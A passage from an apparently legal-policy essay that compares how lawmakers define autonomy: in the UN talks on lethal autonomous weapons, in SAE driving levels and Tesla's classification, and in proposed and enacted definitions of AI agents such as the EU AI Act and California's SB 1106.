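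Taddeo and Blanchard object that high thresholds for autonomy draw attention away from weapons that exist or soon will, and make promises of a ban apply only to imaginary machines. They also argue that the French definition confuses autonomy with a lack of control. A machine can work without intervention and still be under human control, because people have decided where it operates, for how long and against what.

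Their own definition separates the two. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" without intervention. The ability to change the rules by which it changes state, which they describe as learning, is optional. The weapon may operate with or without human control.

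Taddeo and Blanchard's definition includes the Phalanx, because they accept that a rule-based system can be autonomous, and excludes land mines, which only react to a trigger. It may be too wide, however. Because of the word "or", a machine that identifies targets by itself, then waits for a soldier to select one and fire, appears to count as an autonomous weapon. The test of internal states is also hard to apply. A computer scientist can say what it means for a program to change state without direct input, but a customs officer probably can't, and a great deal of ordinary software would pass the test. Taddeo and Blanchard's separation of autonomy from control is more useful than their definition, particularly for AI agents, whose users can change the amount of control at any moment.

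### The six levels of driving automation

In 2018 the GGE acknowledged that a general threshold of autonomy based on technical criteria alone "could pose difficulty". Engineers had already faced this problem with cars. In 2014 SAE International, a professional body that writes vehicle standards, published J3016, a scale of driving automation with six levels. It last revised the scale in 2021.

| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person does |
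|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in without prompting |
| 3 | All of the driving, in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over on request |
| 4 | All of the driving, in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself | Need not take over |
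| 5 | The same, wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counts a car as autonomous from level 3 up. Under the rules it applied in 2020, a company testing such cars on public roads needed a permit and $5 million of insurance. The company also had to report every collision and, once a year, how often its drivers had switched the system off or taken over. These requirements did not apply to level 2 systems. Germany drew a similar line in 2017, when it let drivers of roughly level 3 cars turn their attention from the road, provided the car recorded when the system was in control.

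A system's level depends on what the driver must do, not on how good the system is. In June 2023 California gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for a level 3 system that worked on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's software could by then drive through city streets and turn left across traffic, but it was level 2 because Tesla required the driver to watch the road.

### Tesla at level 2

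Tesla classified its own software as level 2, which the J3016 standard allows. Under J3016, a feature's level reflects what the manufacturer intended it to do, and according to the standard, no set of tests can conclusively verify a level.

In late 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers try the city-driving part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". In letters that the legal-records site PlainSite published in 2021, a company lawyer told the DMV that the feature was at level 2 and that Tesla expected the final release to be too. Meanwhile, Elon Musk was telling investors that the cars would soon drive themselves more reliably than a person. The DMV accepted the classification, so Tesla could let its customers test the software on public roads without the permits and reports that the DMV required of Waymo, which was testing driverless taxis.

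The classification was accurate under the standard, since the software did need constant supervision, though the company may have chosen it because it carried fewer legal duties. The weakness was in the law, which attached nearly all its duties to level 3 and above and so gave a manufacturer a reason to keep a driver nominally responsible for as long as possible.

In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. The case it brought that July, however, was about advertising, and accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The same year, the state legislature banned companies from marketing a level 2 feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car was autonomous. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025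 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there.

The classification eventually constrained Tesla too. In July 2025 the company began a ride service around San Francisco, but it had no permits for autonomous vehicles, so it had to keep a driver at the wheel and the software served only as driver assistance. A month earlier in Austin, Texas, where the rules were looser, Tesla had used very similar software to start a nearly driverless taxi service, with an employee in the front passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat.

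### Scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the agent takes the lead but consults the user for their expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency. Unlike China's category of LAWS, level 5 includes real systems, because an agent with an off switch can still qualify.

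The scale treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. This would take the decision away from the manufacturer, whereas California left it with Tesla.

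Claude Code, the coding agent described earlier, shows how hard it would be to assign that level. In manual mode, a programmer who checks and corrects every edit is closer to a consultant or collaborator than to a level 4 approver, who hears only about the risky steps. In auto mode, a classifier does the checking, and the programmer is close to being an observer. Switching from manual to auto mode in the middle of a task therefore moves the same agent up two or three levels. A programmer who stays in manual mode but approves everything without reading it has in effect made the same change.

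In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents on four scales instead of one: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Together, the grades form a profile of the agent. A driverless taxi, for example, has high autonomy and acts in the physical world, but it does only one kind of work. A chatbot can discuss almost any topic but can change very little by itself.

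If the programmer switches Claude Code to auto mode, its autonomy grade rises while the complexity of its goals and its generality stay roughly the same. Its efficacy depends mostly on its tools and permissions, and would rise if the programmer connected an email account or the company's live database. Separate grades fit the way these products work better than a single level does, and they give a regulator a steadier basis for assigning duties. But five grades on each of the four scales would produce 625 possible profiles, and a statute would still have to specify which of them need a licence. A small firm is unlikely to work out a new profile every time it adds a tool.

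### Duties in proportion to the level

Scales are still useful because they let a law require more of systems that do more by themselves. With only one category, a legislature must either burden everyone or exempt almost everyone. The US road safety regulator avoided that choice in 2021 by ordering companies to report only the more serious crashes involving level 2 systems, but a wider range of crashes involving more automated ones. California's law on misleading names also depends on the scale. Legislators could single out partly automated cars in a few words because the industry already had an agreed term for them, and Tesla could hardly argue that the law did not apply to it after telling the DMV that its software was at level 2.

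Regulating systems in proportion to their autonomy only works if the more autonomous ones are more dangerous, and often they aren't. A level 2 car may be riskier than a level 4 one, since people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely makes mistakes. The British government argued in 2024 that a high-speed air defence system at sea might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. An agent that sorts photographs at level 5 needs less regulation than one that makes bank transfers at level 3. A law could therefore measure what an agent can affect (roughly Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy") as well as its autonomy.

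A law that used such a scale would also have to specify whose setting counts. A workable rule might base the developer's duties on the most autonomous mode it ships and the user's on the mode actually running. Anthropic would then have to test Claude Code as an agent that works unattended, while a programmer who kept it in manual mode would have only light duties. Most coding agents would rank near the top of the scale for their developers' duties, which would make the scale less useful for telling products apart. But a developer could not lower its obligations, as Tesla did, by keeping a person nominally in charge.

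## The list of functions in the weapons definition

Paragraph 25 lists functions that a weapon must be able to perform to count as a LAWS, all of them together, rather than grading weapons by their degree of autonomy. Its main sentence describes a combination of at least one weapon with technological components, "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari calls this wording a mixed success because it leaves open several questions that will probably return in any future negotiation.

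Delegates spent much of 31 August 2026, the first day of their last session, on this paragraph. The Chair wanted as few changes as possible because "every word added is a possible bone of contention", according to a United Nations transcript. Three days later, with a day and a half left, he asked delegates, according to another transcript, not to discuss the paragraph in the formal reading because its wording might still change.

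### Three verbs joined by "and"

The list of functions went back and forth for years, as Sari's history of the drafts shows.

| Text | What the system does without human intervention |
|---|---|
| GGE report, 2019 | Identifies, selects or engages a target |
| Draft, 28 August 2024 | Identifies, selects and engages, or supports these tasks |
| Draft, 8 November 2024 | Identifies and/or selects, and engages |
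| Draft, 12 May 2025 | Selects and engages |
| Draft, 5 September 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages, with a definition of identification |
| Draft, 18 December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages, without that definition |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | Is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging |

A weapon is a LAWS if it performs any one of the three functions by itself when "or" joins the verbs, but it has to perform all three when "and" joins them. According to the Chair's summary of the March 2025 session, supporters of "and/or" wanted a broad description without loopholes, while supporters of "and" wanted to protect weapons that armed forces already use lawfully. Czechia still had the second concern in August 2026, when it asked the group not to automatically cover air and missile defences or systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire.

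Governments were not always careful about the difference between "and" and "or". In March 2025 the supporters of "and" cited the GGE's 2019 report as a precedent, although that report uses "or". Draft treaty articles that the United States, Britain and five other countries submitted in 2023 have "and" in the preamble and "or" in one article.

The talks settled on "and" rather than "or" to join the three functions, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. Critics gave the example of a machine that finds targets and proposes them to a soldier, who approves every one without really looking. If "select" means giving the final approval, the soldier selects the targets and the machine is not a LAWS.

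Sari agrees that this is a problem but doesn't think "or" would solve it. If a person selects each target and the machine does the rest, the person has chosen the target in advance, and subparagraph A excludes weapons whose targets people have chosen. If people identify every object and the machine only applies a preset rule to their findings, people have again chosen the target. Sari is probably right about the logic, but the inattentive soldier is still a problem, because lawyers would argue about whether the soldier had really "determined" the target under subparagraph A instead of whether the soldier had "selected" it.

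### What "identify" means

Identifying a target can mean deciding in advance what will count as one. People do this when they build a target profile, such as a library of the radar signals that enemy air defences give off. It can also mean matching a particular object to that profile. The Harpy identifies its target only in the second sense, by comparing the signals it picks up with a library that its programmers built before launch.

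People write the profiles for practically every weapon in use. If "identify" meant building the profile, Paragraph 25 would cover hardly any existing weapons, much as the old British definition did. Some delegations worried that adding the verb would narrow the description too far or open loopholes, according to the Chair's summary of the March 2026 session.

In September 2025 the ICRC proposed a change that would have removed the ambiguity. It had for years treated identification as part of selection, but now proposed to name it separately and define it as searching the surroundings for possible targets and comparing any person or object found with a preset profile. It also proposed stating that a weapon still meets the definition when a person has set the profile. The Chair's December draft kept the verb "identify" and a version of the statement about profiles, which became subparagraph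 A, but dropped the definition of identification.

Delegates could therefore agree on the word "identify" while meaning different things by it. Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's debates: building a profile, matching an object to it, detecting that something is there, confirming that an object is the specific target the operator had in mind, and judging that the law allows an attack on it.

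The legal meaning of "identify" causes the most trouble. In March 2026 some delegations welcomed the word's return because it strengthened the link with the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians. But matching an object to a profile does not settle its legal status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. A weapon could recognise that bus correctly and still attack it unlawfully. If identifying includes the legal judgement, a weapon that can't make that judgement doesn't identify anything, so it is not a LAWS. The least discriminating weapons would then escape the definition, which is surely the opposite of what those delegations wanted.

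### Selection in stages

People arguing over the verbs assume that either a person or a machine selects a target. Sari compares this assumption with NATO's targeting procedure, in which selection is a long series of steps that each remove some candidates. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Staff put possible targets on a candidate list and check the intelligence about each one. A validation review determines whether each target is lawful, planners rank those that pass, and the commander approves a final list. Before firing, the unit must confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. For targets that appear unexpectedly, soldiers apply similar criteria faster and less formally.

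Computers already do some of this work. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares telephone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Sari classes it as a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because it has no physical effect until a person acts on its output. No existing system automates the whole procedure. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone, reportedly used in Libya in 2020, is most often suggested as an exception because a UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that, even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the drone carried out the earlier steps, such as checking intelligence or validating targets.

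In the autonomous weapons that matter in practice, people choose a category of target and an area to search, and the weapon finds a particular member of the category and attacks it. These weapons fall between a missile flying to fixed coordinates, which selects nothing, and a weapon that runs the whole procedure by itself, which doesn't exist. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

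This division of work explains why the British and American readings of "select" led to different conclusions about the Phalanx. Britain considered the crew's part, which is to decide what kinds of object count as threats. The American definition concerns what happens after activation, when the gun identifies a particular object as a threat.

Sari would drop "identify", let "select" cover the whole process, and ask which tasks people perform before they activate a weapon and which they leave to the weapon. That is a better question, but a legal definition also has to specify which tasks matter. The most important is probably deciding whether a particular object belongs to the chosen category, because Sari shows that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the specific object under attack. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on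 the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

### From "lethal" to "loss of life"

The word "lethal" comes from the GGE's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". Panama objected that the term has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property too. South Korea replied that lethality was an important element of the mandate and that the group should keep the word, with its plain meaning.

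The May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death to a person, but the Chair removed the definition that September as unnecessary. A compromise then kept "lethal" in the name and added subparagraph B. Under B, a LAWS still counts as one even if people can also use it without killing anyone, for example to injure people or destroy objects.

On 31 August 2026 the Chair reopened the compromise by adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. He told delegates he needed the phrase to get consensus, since some governments would not accept the paragraph without it. Panama asked whether a weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing them would now fall outside the text. Austria, Cuba, Nigeria and others thought the phrase contradicted subparagraph B. Switzerland asked what the phrase was meant to exclude.

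China feared that the definition would cover equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, because such equipment might kill someone in extreme circumstances. It proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", but the Chair rejected any test based on design.

Supporters of "with lethal force" had a good reply to the charge of contradiction. France, Australia and South Korea explained that the main sentence would describe what the weapon can do, while subparagraph B would deal with what happens on a particular occasion. A missile that destroys an empty tank is still a weapon that can kill. Japan repeated the argument the next day, according to a United Nations transcript, and supported restoring the word "can", without which the argument is much weaker. The Chair's new draft had left the word out.

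Delegates also looked for a milder phrase. Brazil proposed "physical force", Switzerland proposed just "force", and the United States was open to the Swiss idea. The Chair ended the day with a choice between "with lethal force" and "with force", but the adopted text instead says "in a way that results in loss of life". This is closer to Russia's suggestion, "with lethal consequences", which the Chair had resisted because nobody can know a weapon's consequences until after its use, an objection Pakistan had also made. The words "is capable of" mostly resolve this problem because they make the definition depend on whether the weapon could kill, regardless of whether it has.

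On that reading, the phrase excludes very little. Almost any gun, bomb or missile can kill, including one aimed only at vehicles. The weapons left out are probably those that can only injure or disable, such as a laser that blinds people or a device that burns out a drone's electronics. Subparagraph B doesn't bring them back in, since it concerns lethal weapons that someone uses in a less than lethal way. France pointed out that humanitarian law still applies to any weapon outside the definition, but a treaty built on Paragraph 25 would add nothing to the existing rules for such weapons. The ICRC, whose own definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention death, had asked governments in August not to reduce the scope of the draft, but they did, though probably only slightly.

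### Components "operating together"

A modern weapon may depend on a radar, a computer and a launcher in different places, so a definition has to settle which of them belong to the weapon. In late 2024 the Chair's draft described a LAWS as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, and later drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated". Sari takes this to mean that a component belongs to the system only if the weapon needs it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not part of the weapon. Under a similar test in Australian and Danish military guidance, a weapon system includes the equipment the weapon needs to function as intended.

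Britain complained that "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. On 31 August the Chair replaced it with "operate together", which became "operating together" in the adopted text. He argued that the meaning was the same and that delegations had understood the old phrase in different ways, partly because it sounded different in different languages. Most speakers were willing to accept the change. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that a system's parts could be in separate units. The United Arab Emirates thought the old wording was more precise and the new wording might be broader.

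Sari, too, doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers normally design a launcher and its missile for each other, but parts can also operate together much more loosely. Anduril, an American arms company, advertises its Lattice software as connecting "thousands of sensors and effectors" (effectors are things that act on a target, such as weapons). Suppose that in such a network a camera on a tower spots a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classifies it, and a drone belonging to another unit attacks it, all without human intervention. These machines have operated together, and ten minutes later a different camera and a different drone may do the same. The autonomous weapon then consists of different machines each time, so nobody can list all its parts beforehand.

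Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether their new weapons are lawful. If the camera tower is part of a weapon system, a government may have to review the tower too. Sari finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended this. Australia said the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only pass information to a LAWS, but the main sentence contains no such exception.

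Sari also suggests that, on a literal reading, a component might count simply because it can contribute to an attack. That reading probably goes too far, since Paragraph 25 requires the combination to have the capability, and a camera cannot attack anything by itself. But the paragraph still gives no way to tell where a combination ends. The old wording would not have helped much with networks either. If any of a dozen cameras could have spotted the vehicle, the drone didn't need any particular one, so a strict necessity test would exclude them all.

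### What carries over to AI agents

Selection has stages in an AI agent too. When Claude Code fixes a failing test, the programmer sets the goal, the scaffold's developers decide which tools to offer, the model picks a tool and writes the command, and the permission settings determine whether the command runs. If a law defined an AI agent as software that "plans, selects and executes" actions without human intervention, a company could argue that its product doesn't select anything, because the user approves each command or because a developer wrote the list of tools. Each verb joined by "and" gives companies another such argument. The definition should therefore use as few verbs as possible, and only ones that distinguish agents from ordinary software. "Executes" adds little, because every program executes something. Choosing the next action while the task is running is more distinctive,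 because the author of a conventional script chooses all the steps in advance.

Legislators should also define the verbs they keep. The GGE had a usable definition of "identify" in September 2025, but the next full draft left it out. Leaving a word undefined may help diplomats who need everyone's agreement, but it makes it harder for a company to work out whether it needs a licence.

Deciding which parts belong to the system is probably harder for AI agents than for weapons. The model, the scaffold and the tools may come from different companies, and the agent may use different tools each time it runs. If everything "operating together" belonged to the agent, the agent would include the search engine it used and the mail server that delivered its messages. If only necessary parts belonged to it, a company could exclude any tool the agent could have done without, including the one it used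 to delete a database.

A law could instead draw the boundary around the model and the scaffold, and treat the tools as things the agent can reach. The owner of the search engine would then have no new duties. The scaffold's operator is well placed to record what the agent did, because the scaffold runs the loop and passes on the model's requests. This would work less well when one company's agent hands part of a job to another company's, because each agent has its own scaffold and neither operator sees the whole task. The law would then have to treat them as two agents and decide separately who is responsible for what they do together.

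## Functional definitions of AI agents in law and standards

As of 2026, no country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*, a trade-press overview. Agents instead fall under definitions that legislatures wrote for AI in general, or for automated software long before language models existed. California came close to defining agents separately, but its bill stalled in August 2026.

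*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that more than half of US states had together passed over 100 new AI laws that year by the start of July. None of these laws seems to define agents. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, told California's legislature that its bill would be the first state or federal law to do so. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so another state is unlikely to have passed such a law since. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI systems in terms close to the EU's and has no separate category for agents.

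### Electronic agents

American law has defined one kind of software agent for a quarter of a century. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, the federal law on electronic signatures, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated tool that can independently start an action, or respond to electronic records or to what another party does under a contract. The tool must act at least partly without a person reviewing the action at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this wording is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that 49 states have adopted, has nearly the same definition.

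Claude Code in auto mode clearly fits the definition. So does a script that reorders printer ink when the stock runs low, because the definition doesn't require goals, planning or learning. Claude Code in manual mode is a less clear case, since the programmer approves each step, but the words "in whole or in part" probably cover it.

Being an electronic agent has little legal effect. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable to that person.

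This narrow purpose probably explains much of why the definition has lasted. It covers the ink script, but that does no harm because nobody needs a licence for the script. A company that regrets a price its software agreed to will argue about attribution or mistake, and would gain little by arguing that the software wasn't an electronic agent. Nobody has a reason to redesign a product to escape the term either. But the wording is also simple and names no technology, which would have helped it last whatever its purpose. The official comment to the 1999 act assumed that electronic agents would stay within their programming, but added that AI might one day let some act autonomously and that courts could read the definition accordingly.

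The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar approach in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, which states can copy into their own law. It covers computer systems that can act without human review or intervention, whether they use AI or fixed rules. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't, the model law attributes those actions to whoever uses the system to carry them out.

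The UNCITRAL text also bars a party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known this. The model law therefore deals with the unpredictability of AI in a rule about consequences rather than in the definition. This is neater than China's attempt to include "evolution" in the definition of an autonomous weapon.

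A definition that works for contracts would be nearly useless for safety regulation. If every electronic agent needed testing before release, even the owner of a script that orders ink would have to pay for a test.

### The AI Act's definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act covers any machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may, but need not, keep learning after its release.

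The Commission published draft guidelines on this definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). It formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A program that waits for someone to type in a question still has enough autonomy, as long as nobody specifies its answer exactly. The Commission asks for "some degree" of independence in one paragraph and "some reasonable degree" in another, although little seems to depend on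 the difference. The Act's autonomy threshold excludes almost nothing, whereas the ones China and Britain set for weapons were so high that nothing qualified.

The word "infers" excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Commission's examples of excluded software include an ordinary spreadsheet, a database that sorts customers, and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A spam filter trained on labelled emails counts as an AI system, and so does an early expert system for medical diagnosis, even though human experts supplied its knowledge.

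The boundary is not very clear. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, but it excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula. It also excludes some systems that use machine learning to speed up optimisation. The Commission suggests that one sign of "basic data processing" is that people have used the system for many years, but you can't tell what a system does from how long it has been used. The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that businesses had not received the legal certainty they had hoped for.

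These borderline cases hardly matter for agents built on language models, which infer their outputs under any interpretation of Article 3(1). But the article covers both the spam filter and Claude Code, and gives no way to distinguish them.

The definition comes closest to distinguishing supervised from unsupervised action in its types of output. The European Commission describes recommendations as suggestions for a person to evaluate, which become decisions if they are applied automatically. On that reading, an edit that Claude Code proposes in manual mode is a recommendation, and the same edit in auto mode is a decision. Both are outputs under Article 3(1), so switching modes doesn't change whether the law covers the product. This is an advantage over a definition that depends on whether a person intervened.

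The guidelines' account of goals fits agents less well. It describes explicit objectives as goals the developer encodes in the system, but a coding agent gets its goal from whoever types "fix the failing tests". The Commission's category of implicit objectives, which can arise from a system's interaction with its environment, is probably wide enough to cover this, though the drafters seem to have been thinking of systems built for one task.

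Such a broad definition is tolerable because meeting it triggers few duties. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for, much as Schuett said of the 2021 draft.

### The Commission's answer on agents

By 12 May 2026, the European Commission had added agents to its official answers about the AI Act, according to the law firm ECIJA's note *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). ("RIA" is the Spanish abbreviation for the Act.) The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things, but says the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

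Article 5 of the Act prohibits marketing agents that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in certain harmful ways. The Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that deal with people since August 2026, and a European Commission press release (2026) names such agents alongside chatbots. Agents with high-risk uses, including some in hiring, will face further requirements from December 2027 or August 2028. Separate rules apply to the model inside an agent, and the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk.

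The Commission also reports "broad agreement" that an agent must at least be able to take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect that environment. It offers this as a minimum, not a definition. The test would be too broad as a definition, because even a spam filter meets it by reading incoming mail and moving some of it to another folder.

### Four definitions in California

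State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February 2026 to define "agentic artificial intelligence" in California law. The bill would have required little of anyone outside government. The state's emergency office would have had to consider agents when analysing threats to infrastructure, and an amendment added a requirement that the technology department list the agents that state agencies use. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0, with no opposition on file.

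The June version covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs involve chance, that could do all of three things:

- pursue multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them
- execute actions, for example by running code, using external tools or making purchases
- send data out of its own or its user's network, or get outside the "shell", the program that passes typed commands to a computer

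The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged this definition "neither simple nor broad" in *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026). CAIDP objected that "stochastic" described today's language models and would exempt other designs that were just as risky. An enforcement agency would also have had to prove how stochastic a product was, and a developer could probably have raised doubts just by setting its model to always choose the most likely next word.

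CAIDP also criticised the requirement that an agent have all three capabilities. A coding agent confined to a machine without internet access could delete every file on it and still fall outside the definition, because it couldn't send anything out. The "and" in Paragraph 25 has the same effect, although the owner of a missile can't remove its ability to select targets by changing a setting, as the owner of an agent can with internet access.

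CAIDP's own proposal joined its three alternatives with "or", but required "multiple coordinated AI agents", which excluded a single agent working alone. It also didn't define "AI agents". The committee's staff suggested a shorter wording, which covered systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or execute actions towards complex objectives. This wording included single agents but still used "agents" to define the term.

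The committee adopted a fourth version, proposed by Cabaldon. It covered systems that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing them into tasks or delegating them, adjust their behaviour according to results without waiting for the user's consent, and act in the world. This version dropped the word "stochastic" and turned running code and making purchases into examples.

This definition was the best of the four. It depends on what the system "can" do, so Claude Code would count as an agent even when its user had left it in manual mode. "Adjusting its own behavior based on results" describes the loop in which the model reads an error message and tries something else, which an ordinary script doesn't do.

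It still had faults. The list of examples ended with "operating outside its own", with no noun after "own", and the 2 July text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) has the same gap. The bill also excluded any system that "only responds to direct prompts" and has no access to a network or shell. A company could have argued that this excluded an offline agent that works for ten hours on one typed instruction, because the agent is only responding to a prompt.

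The Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped the bill on 13 August. Its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. According to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update*, the fiscal committees of the two houses held about a quarter of the 854 bills before them that week, and those bills are "effectively dead". The outcome is therefore poor evidence about the definition.

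The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a broad definition because legislators would reuse it in other statutes. Within eighteen months, California's definition of AI had appeared in 13 sections of its codes. The committee argued that a later law can easily narrow a broad term, for example by defining a "covered AI system", but that it is harder to widen a narrow one.

That is good drafting advice if later legislators narrow the term. If they don't, a definition that passed without opposition because it triggered only an inventory requirement could later trigger fines. The electronic-agent definition carried less of this risk because its drafters wrote it for one purpose.

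### The elements side by side

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published separate descriptions of "AI agents" and "agentic AI" in February 2026, based on its analysis of academic definitions. It describes an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. It says "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. The California committee quotes both descriptions.

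| Text | Goal | Planning | Tools | Effect on the outside world | Limited supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act, 2000 | No | No | No | Starts an action or responds to records | No review at the time |
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Explicit or implicit | No | No | Outputs can influence environments | Some autonomy |
| European Commission on agents | No | No | As an example | Actions may affect the environment | No |
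| OECD, "AI agents" | Specific goals | No | As needed | Acts on its environment | Some autonomy |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Complex objectives | Breaks down tasks | No | Works in open-ended environments | Minimal supervision |
| SB 1106, June | Multistep or abstract | Breaks down or delegates tasks | One of several actions | Executes actions and leaves the network or shell | May adapt without consent |
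| SB 1106, July | Multistep or abstract | Breaks down or delegates tasks | As an example | Acts in the world | Adapts without waiting for consent |

Every definition in the table requires some effect on the outside world, but this requirement does the least to distinguish agents from other software, since even a spam filter meets it. Planning distinguishes them best, yet more than half of the definitions omit it.

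Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, does include planning. It describes agents as systems that plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal the user has set. This description is close to California's final wording, but the framework is voluntary, so companies have less reason to look for loopholes.

The US standards institute, NIST, instead described an agent by its parts when it asked for comments on agent security the same month. It said an agent system has at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. A small firm could apply this description quickly, just by checking what it had installed. But the description has the weakness CAIDP found in "stochastic", because a definition by parts can become obsolete when developers change the design. The California committee preferred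 definitions of "what a system does" for this reason.

Official bodies also disagree about what "agentic AI" means. The OECD reserves the term mostly for groups of agents, and the Commission notes that some people use it that way. In the final version of SB 1106, it covered a single agent. A company selling the same product in both places could reasonably think guidance on "agentic AI" applied to it in one but not the other. In *The State of State AI*, its review of state bills from 2025, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum listed "definitional uncertainty" among the persistent problems.

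### The AI Agent Index

Academic researchers have tried applying a definition to real products. The first edition of their AI Agent Index, a public catalogue, listed 67 systems available at the end of 2024. The next edition, covering 2025, listed only 30, although there were certainly more agents by then.

The second list is shorter because the researchers wanted to study the most important products in more detail. To be included, a system had to show enough autonomy, pursue complex goals, interact with its environment and handle a range of tasks. These criteria are close to the four scales that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed. The system also had to be prominent and available to the public, two conditions that kept the list manageable but are unrelated to whether a product is an agent.

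The 30 systems included chat applications with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and business platforms for building agents. The platforms are hard to fit into any definition because a customer might use one to build an agent that drafts replies for approval or one that runs all night without supervision. A regulator would have to decide whether the platform is an agent, a kit for making agents, or both. Chat applications are also hard to classify because the same application may answer a question about history and then book a flight.

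Researchers lose little by leaving out a doubtful or obscure case, but a regulator can't leave it out. A statute could still use prominence as a criterion by exempting products with few users from its heavier duties.

### When the parts come from different companies

Suppose a small online shop in France builds an agent to handle refunds. It rents a model from OpenAI, uses a free scaffold from the internet, and connects a payment tool from a third company.

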